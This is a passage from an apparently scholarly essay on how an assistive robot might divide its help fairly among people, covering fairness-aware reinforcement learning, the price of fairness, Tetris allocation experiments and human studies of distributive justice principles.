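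Another solution is to include the running totals in the state, so that a kitchen where Eva is ahead counts as a different situation from one where Finn is ahead. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this, then rewards the program at each step by how much welfare has risen. In the dessert example, the first purchase raises the product from 0 to 4. Buying the other favorite next raises it by 21, while repeating the first raises it by 12. These rewards add up to the final welfare, so step-by-step optimization works again.

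Siddique and colleagues criticize Fan and colleagues for using expected welfare, which they say can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. But their own theorem, which shows that this method maximizes expected welfare, supports the objective they reject.

The method corrects a program that has already learned to maximize a sum. A second network takes the running totals as input and shifts the program toward fairer actions. In a simulation with four crops, this raised one program's total harvest from about 700 to 804, but its harvest of the most neglected crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. A program trained for fairness from the start harvested 52 units of its most neglected crop and 483 in total. An add-on like this may do little for a person the original program has learned to ignore.

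Adding totals to the state makes the problem much larger. If each person's total can take 100 values, there are 10,000 combinations for two people and 10²⁰ for ten. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) extend Bellman's principle to include time and accumulated reward, and give an algorithm whose expected welfare is provably close to the best possible. The algorithm is practical only for a small, fixed number of people and a smooth welfare function. They found that its policies could be substantially better than the alternatives they tested.

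In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) reduce the amount of experience a robot needs for training. In their simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers who aren't always at the counter. Who is at the counter doesn't depend on who has eaten, so the program can turn each real experience into training examples for many possible histories by changing how many doughnuts each customer has already had. This program reached higher accumulated Nash welfare than the others they trained.

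### How long to remember

Totals also keep growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, give old benefits less weight. At each step, the program multiplies each person's total by a factor γ between 0 and 1, then adds the new benefits. If γ is 0, only the newest benefits count, and if γ is 1, all past benefits count in full. For any γ below 1, a person's total can't exceed the largest possible benefit per step divided by 1 − γ, however long the robot runs.

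A past benefit loses half its weight in about 7 steps when γ = 0.9 and in about 69 steps when γ = 0.99. If a ward robot made one decision every ten minutes, that would take about an hour in the first case and about half a day in the second.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten people, two of whom usually had much more to gain than the rest. A program that remembered everything worked in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps its results were no fairer than those of a program with no memory. Programs with fading memories still learned to share at that length. A half-life of 7 steps was enough under Nash welfare, but maximin required a half-life of about 69 steps.

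Their result is a stronger argument against storing raw totals than against remembering everything. A robot using maximin needs to remember only the gaps between people's totals, which stay small if it keeps those totals close. Alamdari and colleagues used this kind of memory in a simulation of a bank lending to two groups.

Kumar and Yeoh also cite evidence that people discount distant events when they judge fairness. That may explain why people would tolerate a robot that does the same, but it doesn't show that a resident the robot neglected last month has no claim to more time now.

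### Choosing the period

Suppose Ana gains 3 units per minute and Ben 1 on odd days, and they swap rates on even days. The robot has an hour each day. The table shows how much each person gains per day on average:

| Welfare function | Applied to each day | Applied to each pair of days |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90 | 90 |
| Nash welfare | 60 | 90 |
| Maximin | 45 | 90 |

Giving the whole hour each day to whoever gains more that day maximizes all three functions over the two days. Applying maximin within each day instead halves the benefit to each person, including whoever is worse off.

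Very short periods can reverse a rule's effect. In the original case, Ana always gains 3 units per minute with the robot and Ben gains 1. The robot can be with only one of them each minute, so the other gets 0. If the rules are applied minute by minute, maximin and Nash welfare therefore score every choice 0. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of the larger gain and sends the robot to Ana every minute, exactly as the sum does. Applied to the whole hour, leximin gives Ben 45 minutes.

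Assessing fairness over a longer period allows more efficient plans but can leave people waiting. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but after two months the first has left country B with none, and people there may have fallen ill. They therefore distinguish four kinds of fairness by when we assess it: *long-term* fairness only at the end, *periodic* fairness at regular intervals, *anytime* fairness at every step, and *bounded* fairness at chosen events, such as after every dozen doughnuts.

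More frequent checks can still miss that one country is repeatedly ahead. Suppose the countries get alternate shipments of 20,000, in the order A, B, A, B. Country A is ahead after the first and third months and never behind. In the order A, B, B, A, each country is ahead once. Adding up the monthly products gives both schedules the same score, because a single score for each month doesn't show which country was ahead. Alamdari and colleagues suggest tracking how far each person is above or below the average and adding up those differences over time, which favors the second order.

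Recent work also examines the timing of turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) argues that equal totals can be misleading when the order of allocations matters as much as the amounts. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how regular the gaps between each participant's turns are. Other studies require fairness at repeated checkpoints, but as *Online House Allocation with Subsidy* (2026) notes, they assume that the planner knows in advance which items will arrive. A ward robot rarely knows what patients will ask for next.

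The period over which a robot averages fairness should depend mainly on how long someone can wait without harm. Two lunches tomorrow don't make up for a missed lunch today, so the robot should make sure that everyone eats each day. Missed conversation is easier to make up later, so a week may be a sensible period for it. One robot may therefore need several periods. In simulated hiring, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) found that the length of the remembered history affected fairness between individuals more than fairness between groups. The choice of period is therefore likely to matter for a robot that serves a few named people.

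### When people join or leave

Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is alone with a robot for ten steps before Bob arrives. If each step gives 1 unit to whoever the robot helps, maximin with a perfect memory gives Bob the next ten steps. Alice could fairly object that she took nothing from Bob, who wasn't there. If the robot instead discounts past benefits by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step, Bob gets five steps in a row before Alice gets another.

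Fading memory reduces the problem but doesn't address her objection, because Bob is still compensated for a period when he had no claim on the robot. Starting him at Alice's current total would be more principled, since they would then share equally from his first day. In a larger group, the designer could start him at the average. Resetting everyone to zero is simpler, but it would cancel any compensation due to residents who had been waiting.

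Departures matter most when the robot has postponed someone's help. If it plans to make up for Ben's bad week next month but he goes home on Friday, he never gets that help. On a ward where patients stay four days, the period over which the robot balances its help should be shorter than that. A hotel robot may meet each guest only once, so it can't compensate anyone later. When two guests need the same help at the same moment, it can still give them an equal chance of getting it.

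## What a fairer division costs the group

A robot that shares its help more evenly often does less good in total. If Ana gets the whole hour, the robot produces 180 units of benefit. Equal time produces 120, and equal benefit produces 90. In 2011, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis gave this loss a name, the *price of fairness*, and measured it as a share of the highest possible total:

price = (highest total − total under the fairer plan) / highest total

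Ana and Ben together lose 60 of the 180 units, or one third, under Nash welfare. They lose half under leximin, and one sixth if each person is guaranteed 25% of the hour. When Cem joins them, the loss rises to 44% under Nash welfare and 56% under leximin.

### What makes fairness expensive

The price depends heavily on how much more one person gains than the other. The table keeps Ben's rate fixed and changes Ana's:

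| Ana's gain per minute, relative to Ben's | Price under Nash welfare | Price under leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 0% |
| Twice | 25% | 33% |
| 3 times | 33% | 50% |
| 10 times | 45% | 82% |
| 300 times | 49.8% | 99.3% |

Between two people, Nash welfare never loses more than half of the highest possible total, while leximin can lose almost all of it. The limit for Nash welfare follows from a guarantee in Mandal and Gan's proof that each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the most any policy could give them. The highest possible total can't exceed the sum of everyone's individual bests, so Nash welfare achieves at least 1/*n* of that total and loses at most 1 − 1/*n* of it. This limit is useful for a couple sharing a robot, but it allows a loss of 95% in a care home with 20 residents.

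With diminishing returns, the group loses less total benefit by dividing time more fairly. If benefits grow with the square root of time, as in the earlier example, the loss drops from 33% to 11% under Nash welfare but only from 50% to 40% under leximin, which still gives Ben most of the hour.

Under rank-weighted welfare, if gains don't diminish, the share of total utility that the group loses jumps from zero to one half as the weight on the lower utility passes ¾. A designer therefore can't use this rule to make the division a little fairer for a small loss unless a compromise is available.

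How much a fairer division reduces the group's total also depends on the period over which the robot is fair. When Ana and Ben swapped rates every day, applying maximin to each day halved the total, while applying it to each pair of days did not reduce it.

### The worst possible price

Bertsimas and colleagues asked how high the price can go when the planner knows little about the situation except the number of people. They assumed that everyone could gain the same amount if the robot served that person alone. They also assumed that the robot can mix plans, so that any average of two achievable outcomes is achievable too. Under these assumptions, the price for *n* people is at most

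- 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for Nash welfare
- 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for maximin

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) improves the limit for Nash welfare. Its limits are tight, meaning that the price reaches them in some situation. The original limit for maximin was already tight.

| People | Nash welfare, 2011 limit | Nash welfare, tight limit | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
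| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 60.0% | 81.9% |

An example with two people shows how the loss can reach 6.7%. Suppose Finn gains 1 unit for each minute the robot spends with him, so he could gain 60 in an hour. Eva gains about 1.37 units per minute but can't gain more than 60 in all. The total is highest, at about 76 units, if the robot spends 44 minutes with Eva, which brings her to her limit, and the other 16 with Finn. Nash welfare gives each of them 30 minutes, for a total of about 71.

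Ana and Ben break the first assumption. Her best is 180 units and his is 60, so a price of 33% doesn't contradict a limit of 6.7%. *Tight Bounds* also covers unequal bests. For two people whose bests differ by a factor *r* of about 1.62 or more, the limit for Nash welfare is

½ × (1 − 1/*r*)

With *r* = 3, this is exactly one third. So the group loses as much from Nash welfare in Ana and Ben's case as it can in any situation with the same two bests.

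For these bests, the limit in *Tight Bounds* on the loss from max-min fairness is also one third of the highest possible total utility, yet under leximin Ana and Ben lose one half. The two rules differ when bests are unequal. Max-min fairness in the paper, which follows Bertsimas and colleagues, first maximizes the smallest *fraction* of their own best that anyone gets. For Ana and Ben that means equal time, which gives each half of their best. Leximin compares their utilities directly and gives Ben more time.

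In larger groups, even maximizing Nash welfare can sacrifice much of the group's total welfare when one person has much more to gain than the others. If nine people all have the same highest possible welfare, the loss can't exceed 44% of the largest total the group could reach. That limit rises toward 89% as one person's highest possible welfare grows and the others' shrink.

The price of fairness can be much lower in practice than in the worst case. *Tight Bounds* cites work by Dickerson and colleagues, who found a small price of fairness in a standard model of kidney exchange. It also cites a study of US heart transplants by Hasankhani and Khademi, in which Nash welfare had a lower price of fairness than max-min fairness. Like these systems, ward robots may serve many recipients with different needs, but a designer can't determine their price of fairness from transplant data.

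### Is the lost total really a loss?

Calculating the price of fairness means adding up people's utilities, so it raises every problem of comparing them. For example, if Ana's and Ben's utilities are both put on a range from 0 to 1, every split of the hour gives the same total, and the price of fairness is zero. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* accepts giving everyone the same maximum utility where utilities only describe each person's preferences, but not where they measure something comparable, such as years of life, flight delays or money. Anyone who says that fairness reduces Ana and Ben's total utility by a third is already assuming that her minute is worth three of his.

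Someone can accept those comparisons and still deny that the group is worse off. Compared with the utilitarian plan, equal time gives Ana 90 fewer units and Ben 30 more. A utilitarian counts this as a loss of 60. A prioritarian may think that Ben's first 30 units matter more than Ana's last 90, in which case the fairer plan is an improvement even though it lowers the total. The "price" is still useful to both, because it measures how much total benefit the more even plan gives up.

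### Programs that learn to share

The bounds assume a planner who already knows what every plan would achieve. A learning program may fall short of its objective, so simulations provide separate evidence of how much the group loses under a fairer division.

In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) placed four programs on a five-by-five grid with a single resource. A program earned 1 point for each step it occupied the resource's square, and two programs couldn't share a square. Each program could detect only the squares around it. The recipients here are the learning programs themselves, and no robot divides the resource among them.

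Jiang and Lu gave each program a "fair-efficient" reward. Let *u* be a program's average points per step so far, *ū* the group's average, *c* the most anyone can earn in a step, and ε a small constant. The reward is

(*ū*/*c*) / (ε + |*u*/*ū* − 1|)

The top of the fraction rises when the group uses the resource more. The bottom grows when a program is far above or below the average, which lowers the fraction, so a program that is ahead has a reason to let others use the resource. To make this easier to learn, each program has a controller that switches between several behaviors. One pursues the program's own points, and the rest learn varied behavior that the controller can use to let other programs catch up. The programs can estimate the group's average by exchanging estimates with their neighbors, which a single robot wouldn't need to do.

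In the grid, purely self-interested programs used the resource the most in total, but one of them held it almost all the time, with a utility of 0.88, while the lowest utility was 0. Jiang and Lu's method had the highest minimum utility and the smallest relative spread, with only slightly lower total use. Some loss of use was unavoidable because only one program could use the resource at a time and changing places takes moves.

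Programs that were all rewarded with the group's average did worse on total use than the selfish ones, even though they were trained to raise that total. The average depends on every program's behavior, so it is hard for one program to learn what its own moves contributed. Rewarding every program for the group's minimum caused the same problem. A comparison between trained programs therefore doesn't give the price of fairness as defined above, because it also reflects how easy each objective is to learn.

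The fair-efficient reward can favor an outcome that is much worse for everyone, which these results don't show. Suppose ε is 0.1 and *c* is 1. If two programs have utilities of 0.6 and 0.2, each is 50% away from their average, and each gets a reward of about 0.67. If both have only 0.07, each gets a higher reward of 0.7. Jiang and Lu prove that their programs will waste nothing in the long run, but the proof assumes that the programs can divide the resource in any proportion over time. A robot often can't turn one person's loss into another's gain so easily, so a rule that always ranks Pareto improvements higher would be safer.

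Rank-weighted welfare with positive weights is such a rule. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) adapts three standard learning algorithms to maximize it and tests them in three simulated domains. The paper applies the weights to each user's expected total reward, or to the long-run average per step. A program can then act optimally without remembering who has received what, although it may have to randomize its actions, and the result may be unfair in any one episode.

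Zimmer and colleagues extended rank-weighted welfare to groups of learning programs in 2021. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes each network in their design as containing a self-oriented policy and a team-oriented one. Jiang and Lu's controller also separates individual and group interests.

A fairer division can greatly reduce the total. In the 2026 four-crop simulation by Siddique and colleagues, the program trained for fairness from the start harvested far more of its most neglected crop than the program that first learned to maximize the total and was then corrected toward fairness, but its total harvest was 40% lower.

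The correction raised that program's total harvest by about 15%, which would be impossible if the program had already found the highest total. A designer who uses an imperfect program as the baseline can easily underestimate how much fairness reduces the total, or wrongly conclude that it doesn't reduce it at all.

### A robot that hands out blocks

People, unlike simulated crops, can resent being neglected, and they may work less hard when a robot favors a teammate. The favored teammate may also improve with practice. Either effect changes the group's total.

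Malte Jung and colleagues studied this with a physical robot in *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018). In a laboratory study with 124 participants, the robot gave people the wooden blocks they needed to build a tower together. How it distributed the blocks affected how participants judged performance and how teammates related to each other. Claure and colleagues report that a person controlled the robot behind the scenes, and that the distribution affected teams' satisfaction but not their task performance. Jung later said in Fleischman's *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm* (2023) that whenever the robot seemed to prefer one person, the other got upset.

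### Tetris with a guaranteed minimum

Physical robots make experiments slow, so the same research group moved to an online version of Tetris, in which players fit falling pieces together to clear lines. Claure and colleagues used it in 2020 to test their bandit algorithm with minimum shares. They told pairs of strangers that a robot would decide who controlled the pieces and that the goal was the highest possible team score. In each of 30 turns, the algorithm chose one player to control the next seven pieces.

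Claure and colleagues removed eight participants whose identification didn't match, which left 282 people in 141 pairs. Each pair played with a minimum share of 25%, 33% or 50%. They left out a version with no minimum because in pilot games it divided the pieces much as the 25% version did. They expected a lower minimum to reduce the weaker players' trust and raise team scores.

The trust results partly followed the same pattern. Weaker players trusted the 33% system more than the 25% system (p = 0.037, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 4% of the time). Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.061).

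Fairness ratings didn't differ significantly between the three versions. In the 25% version, weaker players rated their own treatment 3.97 out of 7, and stronger players rated theirs 4.82. One participant thought that giving the more competent player more turns "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

Team scores didn't differ significantly, and the median score was higher with larger minimums. Weaker players tended to score less per turn in the 25% version. Claure and colleagues suggest that people who got fewer turns may have put in less effort, which would cancel some of the benefit of favoring their partner.

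That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Claure and colleagues labeled players "weak" or "strong" only after the game, based on how they performed. A player who started badly could get fewer turns, practice less, and end up as the weak player partly because of the algorithm. A group of such players would score poorly per turn even if everyone tried equally hard.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting a modest drop in the team's score. If the stronger player scores 3 points per turn and the weaker player 2, dividing the turns 75 to 25 gives an average of 2.75 points per turn, while an equal division gives 2.5, or 9% less. The real divisions were often more even than 75 to 25, so the expected loss was smaller still. Team scores in Tetris vary widely, and a difference of a few percent could easily go undetected with 141 pairs.

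### Tetris with nine turns out of ten

Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, tried a much larger inequality. In some of their 116 pairs, one player controlled 90% of the pieces, while in the rest each controlled half. The algorithm chose the favored player at random, regardless of skill, and it chose again after every piece instead of every seven. Either player could end the game for both, but only after five minutes.

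Half of the design concerned who seemed to be in charge. Some pairs read that another person was allocating the pieces and others that an AI was, though an algorithm always did it. This made no significant difference to how fair people found the allocation. (Claure and colleagues also report that favored players saw their partner as less dominant when they believed an AI had chosen. The averages in the paper support this, but the regression coefficient points the other way, so the finding is uncertain.)

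Unequal teams scored 896 points on average and equal teams 548, which is 39% less. Players who got few pieces paid for this in other ways:

| Average rating | 10% of pieces | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the division (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to partner (1 to 7) | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to allocator (1 to 7) | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |

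Players noticed the inequality but underestimated it. Those with 10% of the pieces thought they had controlled about 24%, and those with 90% thought they had controlled about 70%.

Unequal teams probably did score higher, although the evidence is weaker for pairs who believed an AI was allocating the pieces. For those pairs, Claure and colleagues report an advantage of 194 points in their regression and mark it as highly significant. But its standard error, a measure of the likely chance error, is 175, so chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. For pairs who believed a person was allocating the pieces, the same regression implies an advantage of about 486 points. The average of the two is roughly 340 points, with a standard error of about 122, and a difference of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

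Every player received $4 whatever the team scored, so the points measure output rather than how much the players benefited. Even a reliable difference in points therefore wouldn't be a price of fairness in the original sense. A utilitarian would also count the boredom of watching someone else play and the distance people felt from their partner, and including these could give the equal division the higher total utility.

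### Why the experiments disagree

The studies clearly differ in how unequally they divided the turns. The weaker player in the 2020 study always had at least about a quarter of the turns, and often more, while the disadvantaged player in the 2023 study had a tenth. An effect too small to detect with a 75 to 25 split might be visible at 90 to 10.

But skill makes the disagreement harder to explain. The 2020 algorithm was meant to favor the better player, which should have made inequality more productive. In 2023 it favored the weaker player about half the time. If each person had a fixed score per piece, favoring someone at random would produce the same average as dividing the pieces equally, because the gains and losses would cancel. The extra points must have come from concentrating the pieces on one person, regardless of skill.

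Practice could explain this. In Fleischman's report, Claure says that someone who gets 90% of the turns will eventually become better at the game than two average players who split them. The 2020 experiment offers some support: scores rose significantly over time in two of its three versions, mostly in the first half of the game. Claure also says that a team does better when a strong player gets most of the pieces, but that can't by itself explain the average when that player is chosen at random.

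Favoring one player at random could score higher on average than sharing if a good player's advantage grows with control. Suppose a pair scores 1,300 points when the better player has most of the pieces, 500 when the weaker one does, and 550 when they share. Favoring one at random then averages 900. Tetris may well work like this, because a round ends when the pieces reach the top and a careless partner can spoil a careful player's board. The favored players' scores also varied widely, with an average of 28 points per turn and a standard deviation of 50, as one would expect if a few of them did extremely well. The 2020 games all had 210 pieces, which left less room for a skilled player to pull ahead by lasting longer.

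Partners' strategies may also conflict. Claure and colleagues suggest that one player might clear single lines while the other stacks pieces to clear several at once. With a 90-to-10 division, control switched between players about twice in every ten pieces, compared with at least five times under equal division. In the 2020 game, each turn lasted seven pieces, so control switched less often and equal division may have been less disruptive.

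If frequent handovers cause the loss, the robot can give each person longer turns and still divide its help equally over the day. In Tetris, each player could have 90% of the pieces in alternate games. If the loss comes from too little practice, alternating would help less, because each player would get only half as much practice as a permanent favorite. And if one person uses the robot's help much better, alternating would lose part of the gain whenever the other person had a turn. Neither experiment tested alternating games, so they don't show how much of the 39% a robot could recover without permanently favoring anyone.

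## Which principle people choose

In the Tetris experiments, an algorithm imposed the division and players could only react to it. Other researchers have asked people to choose the rule themselves. What we can learn from these choices depends heavily on which rules the researchers offered, because different welfare functions often recommend the same option.

### Choosing for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that recruited 2,508 people, and analyzes the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with an AI assistant that could add to people's harvests. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and a larger harvest earned a larger bonus. The other three players were always bots, although participants in most of the studies thought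 they were people.

Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect trees for the players who started out most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with dense fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, as behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, while the rest already knew.

The table shows how much not knowing raised the odds of helping the disadvantaged:

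| Study | What was different | Recruited | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | Not significant |

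If 40% of informed participants chose to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63% of uninformed participants did. The two large studies give a better estimate of the size of the effect, because the estimate from study 1 is very imprecise.

After the harvest, each participant got a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round. Weidinger and colleagues focused on people whose first choice had helped them but would now help someone else. Those who had first chosen without knowing their field were more likely to repeat their choice, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3 in the first three studies. The difference was not significant in the last two.

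Among participants in study 2 who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the uninformed group chose it again, compared with 30% of the informed group. In both groups, only about a third of those who had chosen to maximize the total did so again once it stopped helping them (29% and 33%).

This doesn't necessarily mean that choosing behind a veil makes people more committed. The informed participants in this comparison had picked a principle they knew would benefit them, so many probably chose it for that reason and dropped it when it no longer did. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to their principle.

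Attitudes to risk had little to do with the choice. Among uninformed participants in study 1, they accounted for 6.5% of the variation, by a standard approximate measure, while mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2%. Political orientation accounted for 2.5% at most. However, the fairness figure comes from people's own explanations of their choices, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness whatever their actual reason. The low figure for risk is more informative, though a short questionnaire may not capture how cautious people are in a game like this.

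The result of Study 4 is hard to explain by concern for other people, because participants knew that no other person was in the group. They were still more likely to help the disadvantaged when they didn't know their own field, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.049). Study 5 suggests that the wording matters. Participants saw the same bar charts of outcomes, but without the phrase "most disadvantaged" the effect was no longer significant. The sample was small, so the study may have missed an effect. Even so, Gabriel and McKee (2023) overstate the results in *How can we build human values into AI?* when they write that the pattern emerged consistently in all five versions.

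The choice could distinguish maximizing the total from giving priority to people who have less, but not one way of giving priority from another. Suppose the four harvests are 5, 15, 40 and 60 trees, and the assistant can add either 10 trees to the smallest or 20 to the largest. Adding to the largest gives the higher total. But Nash welfare is the product of the harvests, which triples if the assistant adds to the smallest and rises by only a third if it adds to the largest. Nash welfare therefore favors helping the disadvantaged here, as maximin and leximin do. Participants who chose to help the disadvantaged may have wanted any of these three rules, and Nash welfare was not a separate option.

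### A high average with a floor

When people can choose a compromise, they rarely choose maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, had groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland discuss four principles for distributing income:

- maximize the lowest income
- maximize the average income
- maximize the average, but guarantee everyone a minimum, or "floor"
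- maximize the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

In most of the experiments, the group had to agree unanimously on a principle. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted it and randomly assigned each student a place in that distribution. Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, about 78% chose the average with a floor, ten chose the highest average, and only one chose the highest minimum. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) had already reported that students overwhelmingly preferred a floor.

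This result is more consistent with the one about the AI assistant than it seems. People who want a floor and then a high average have to pick one of the extremes when offered only two principles. They will choose to help the disadvantaged if the worst-off player seems to be below an acceptable level. So a majority can choose helping the disadvantaged when there are two options, even if almost no one chooses maximin when there are four.

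The groups agreed that there should be an income floor but set it at different levels. The floor averaged about $10,300 to $11,300 a year at the three North American universities and about $19,700 in Warsaw, and it varied widely within each site. Rawls complained that people who favor a guaranteed minimum don't explain how they set its level, and that complaint therefore applies to these students too.

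Their reasons also apply only partly to a robot. Many students wanted a floor so that nobody would starve, but opposed a higher one because it would weaken the incentive to work. A care home resident doesn't earn time with the robot by working, so this reason for stopping at a floor doesn't apply. Other reasons might, such as the large losses that maximin can impose on everyone else.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer take their results as evidence against both Rawls and Harsanyi. The case against Harsanyi is weaker, because he argued for maximizing average utility, not average income. Suppose utility is the square root of income. Incomes of $5,000, $25,000 and $45,000 have a higher average than $12,000, $22,000 and $38,000, but the second set has the higher average utility. A utilitarian who thinks that money matters more to poorer people might well vote for an income floor.

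The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch had people choose how to divide money between two players before they knew which player they would be. The most unequal division was (240, 0). Each step toward equality took 20 units from the first player and gave the second only 10, until both had 80. If we take money as utility, the three main rules favor different divisions. The sum is highest at (240, 0), the product at (120, 60), and the minimum at (80, 80). According to Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, only 13.7% of her participants followed the difference principle, which maximizes the minimum.

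Teng and colleagues thought earlier experiments had missed Rawls's point, because losing a few dollars is very different from losing the means to pursue one's plans. They offered the same options but added a paid task in which people moved sliders to the exact middle. In one version, players could see the slider's position as a number only if they had received at least 75 units. The equal split was the only division that let both players see the number, and a clear majority chose it.

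That majority doesn't show a preference for maximin over the sum. Each completed slider earned 30 units. According to the paper's calculation, anyone who expected the numbers to help them complete at least three more sliders would maximize their own expected earnings by choosing the equal split. That split would also give the two players the higher total. The experiment better supports finding out which needs must be met before anything else is useful to people. If a resident can't join any of the day's activities until the robot has helped her dress, maximizing the sum may favor helping her first too.

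### Vitamins and tastes

*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) contains some of the most useful evidence for a robot's designer. Its questionnaire asked young people in Israel how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both care only about the vitamin, and they can't trade afterward.

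Smith should get all the avocados, so only the grapefruit remain to be divided. Giving Jones all 12 produces 1,200 milligrams for him and 600 for Smith, which maximizes both the sum and the product. Giving Jones 8 and Smith 4 produces 800 milligrams each, which is the maximin solution. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose the maximin solution and 2% chose giving Jones all the grapefruit.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then made Smith absorb the vitamin less well. In another version, they kept the original numbers but described tastes instead of needs. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents for either. Different people answered each version:

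| What the numbers describe | Smith's gain relative to Jones's | Maximin | Highest sum and product | Half of each fruit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50% | 82% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Needs | 20% | 82% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Needs | 9.1% | 38% | 12% | 17% | 33% |
| Tastes | 50% | 28% | 35% | 9% | 28% |
| Tastes | 20% | 6% | 47% | 12% | 35% |

Most respondents compensated Smith for his poor metabolism, but only up to a point. When he absorbed 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, maximin would have left Jones with just 2 grapefruit, and most people rejected that division. They seem to have shared some of Harsanyi's worry about a person who is very hard to help. But few of them chose to maximize the sum.

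When the goods were a matter of taste, support for maximin was much lower and fell further as Smith's enjoyment declined. The quantities are the same as in the versions about needs, so no welfare function based only on these numbers can match both sets of answers. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) reports the same reversal from a follow-up study, in which people gave larger shares of a needed good to those who got less out of it, but gave larger shares of an enjoyed good to those who got more out of it. Only a minority wanted shares to follow people's differing beliefs about what the goods contained, which counts against a robot that gives someone more help because of what they believe.

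A defender of Nash welfare could reply that we are measuring utility from the wrong zero point. If Jones and Smith each need 700 milligrams to stay healthy, we can set zero there. The product of their utilities is then highest when Jones gets 8.5 grapefruit, close to the popular answer. But respondents weren't given such a threshold, and someone still has to decide to apply one to vitamins but not to tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel point out that the line between needs and tastes is often unclear, as with a sculptor whose art requires expensive materials. On a ward, a daily walk could be a pleasure for one patient and a medical need for another.

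People may also want to reward merit. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports three US online experiments on how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. The options were to give everything to the applicant with the better repayment record, split the money equally, or split it in proportion to their repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer the proportional split. None of the three main welfare functions divides money by repayment rate as such, so an experiment offering only those three would have missed this preference.

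### Rent and television

People have more reason to think about their answers when the dispute is real. Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017), in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, studied housemates who had used the website Spliddit to assign rooms and divide the rent. Each person's utility is the value they place on their room minus the rent they pay for it. There are usually many envy-free solutions, in which nobody would rather have another room at its price, and some give the housemates very unequal utilities.

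In one case, an arbitrary envy-free solution left three housemates with gains of $21, $186 and $825. The maximin solution, which is the envy-free solution with the highest minimum gain, kept everyone in the same rooms but changed the rents so that each gained $344. Gal and colleagues invited 344 Spliddit users to compare an arbitrary envy-free solution with the maximin solution for their own apartment, and 46 took part. On average, they rated the maximin solution significantly higher, both for themselves and for the others.

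This is good evidence that people dislike needless inequality, but it doesn't favor maximin over Nash welfare. Changing the rents only moves money between housemates, so both solutions have the same total gain. When a solution equalizes everyone's gains, as it did in many of these cases, it maximizes the product as well as the minimum. Gal and colleagues also proved that their maximin solution always has the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off housemates, and they think this gap mattered most to participants. The choice is harder for a robot that has to reduce the total gain to help Ben.

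In *Group modeling*, Masthoff asked what a group should watch on television together. In one experiment, 39 students saw how three viewers rated ten clips from 1 to 10 and chose what the group should see if there was time for one clip, two, and so on up to seven. Their choices showed signs of several rules, including the highest average rating and "least misery", which ranks each clip by its lowest rating. The students also cared about fairness and about sparing each viewer clips they hated.

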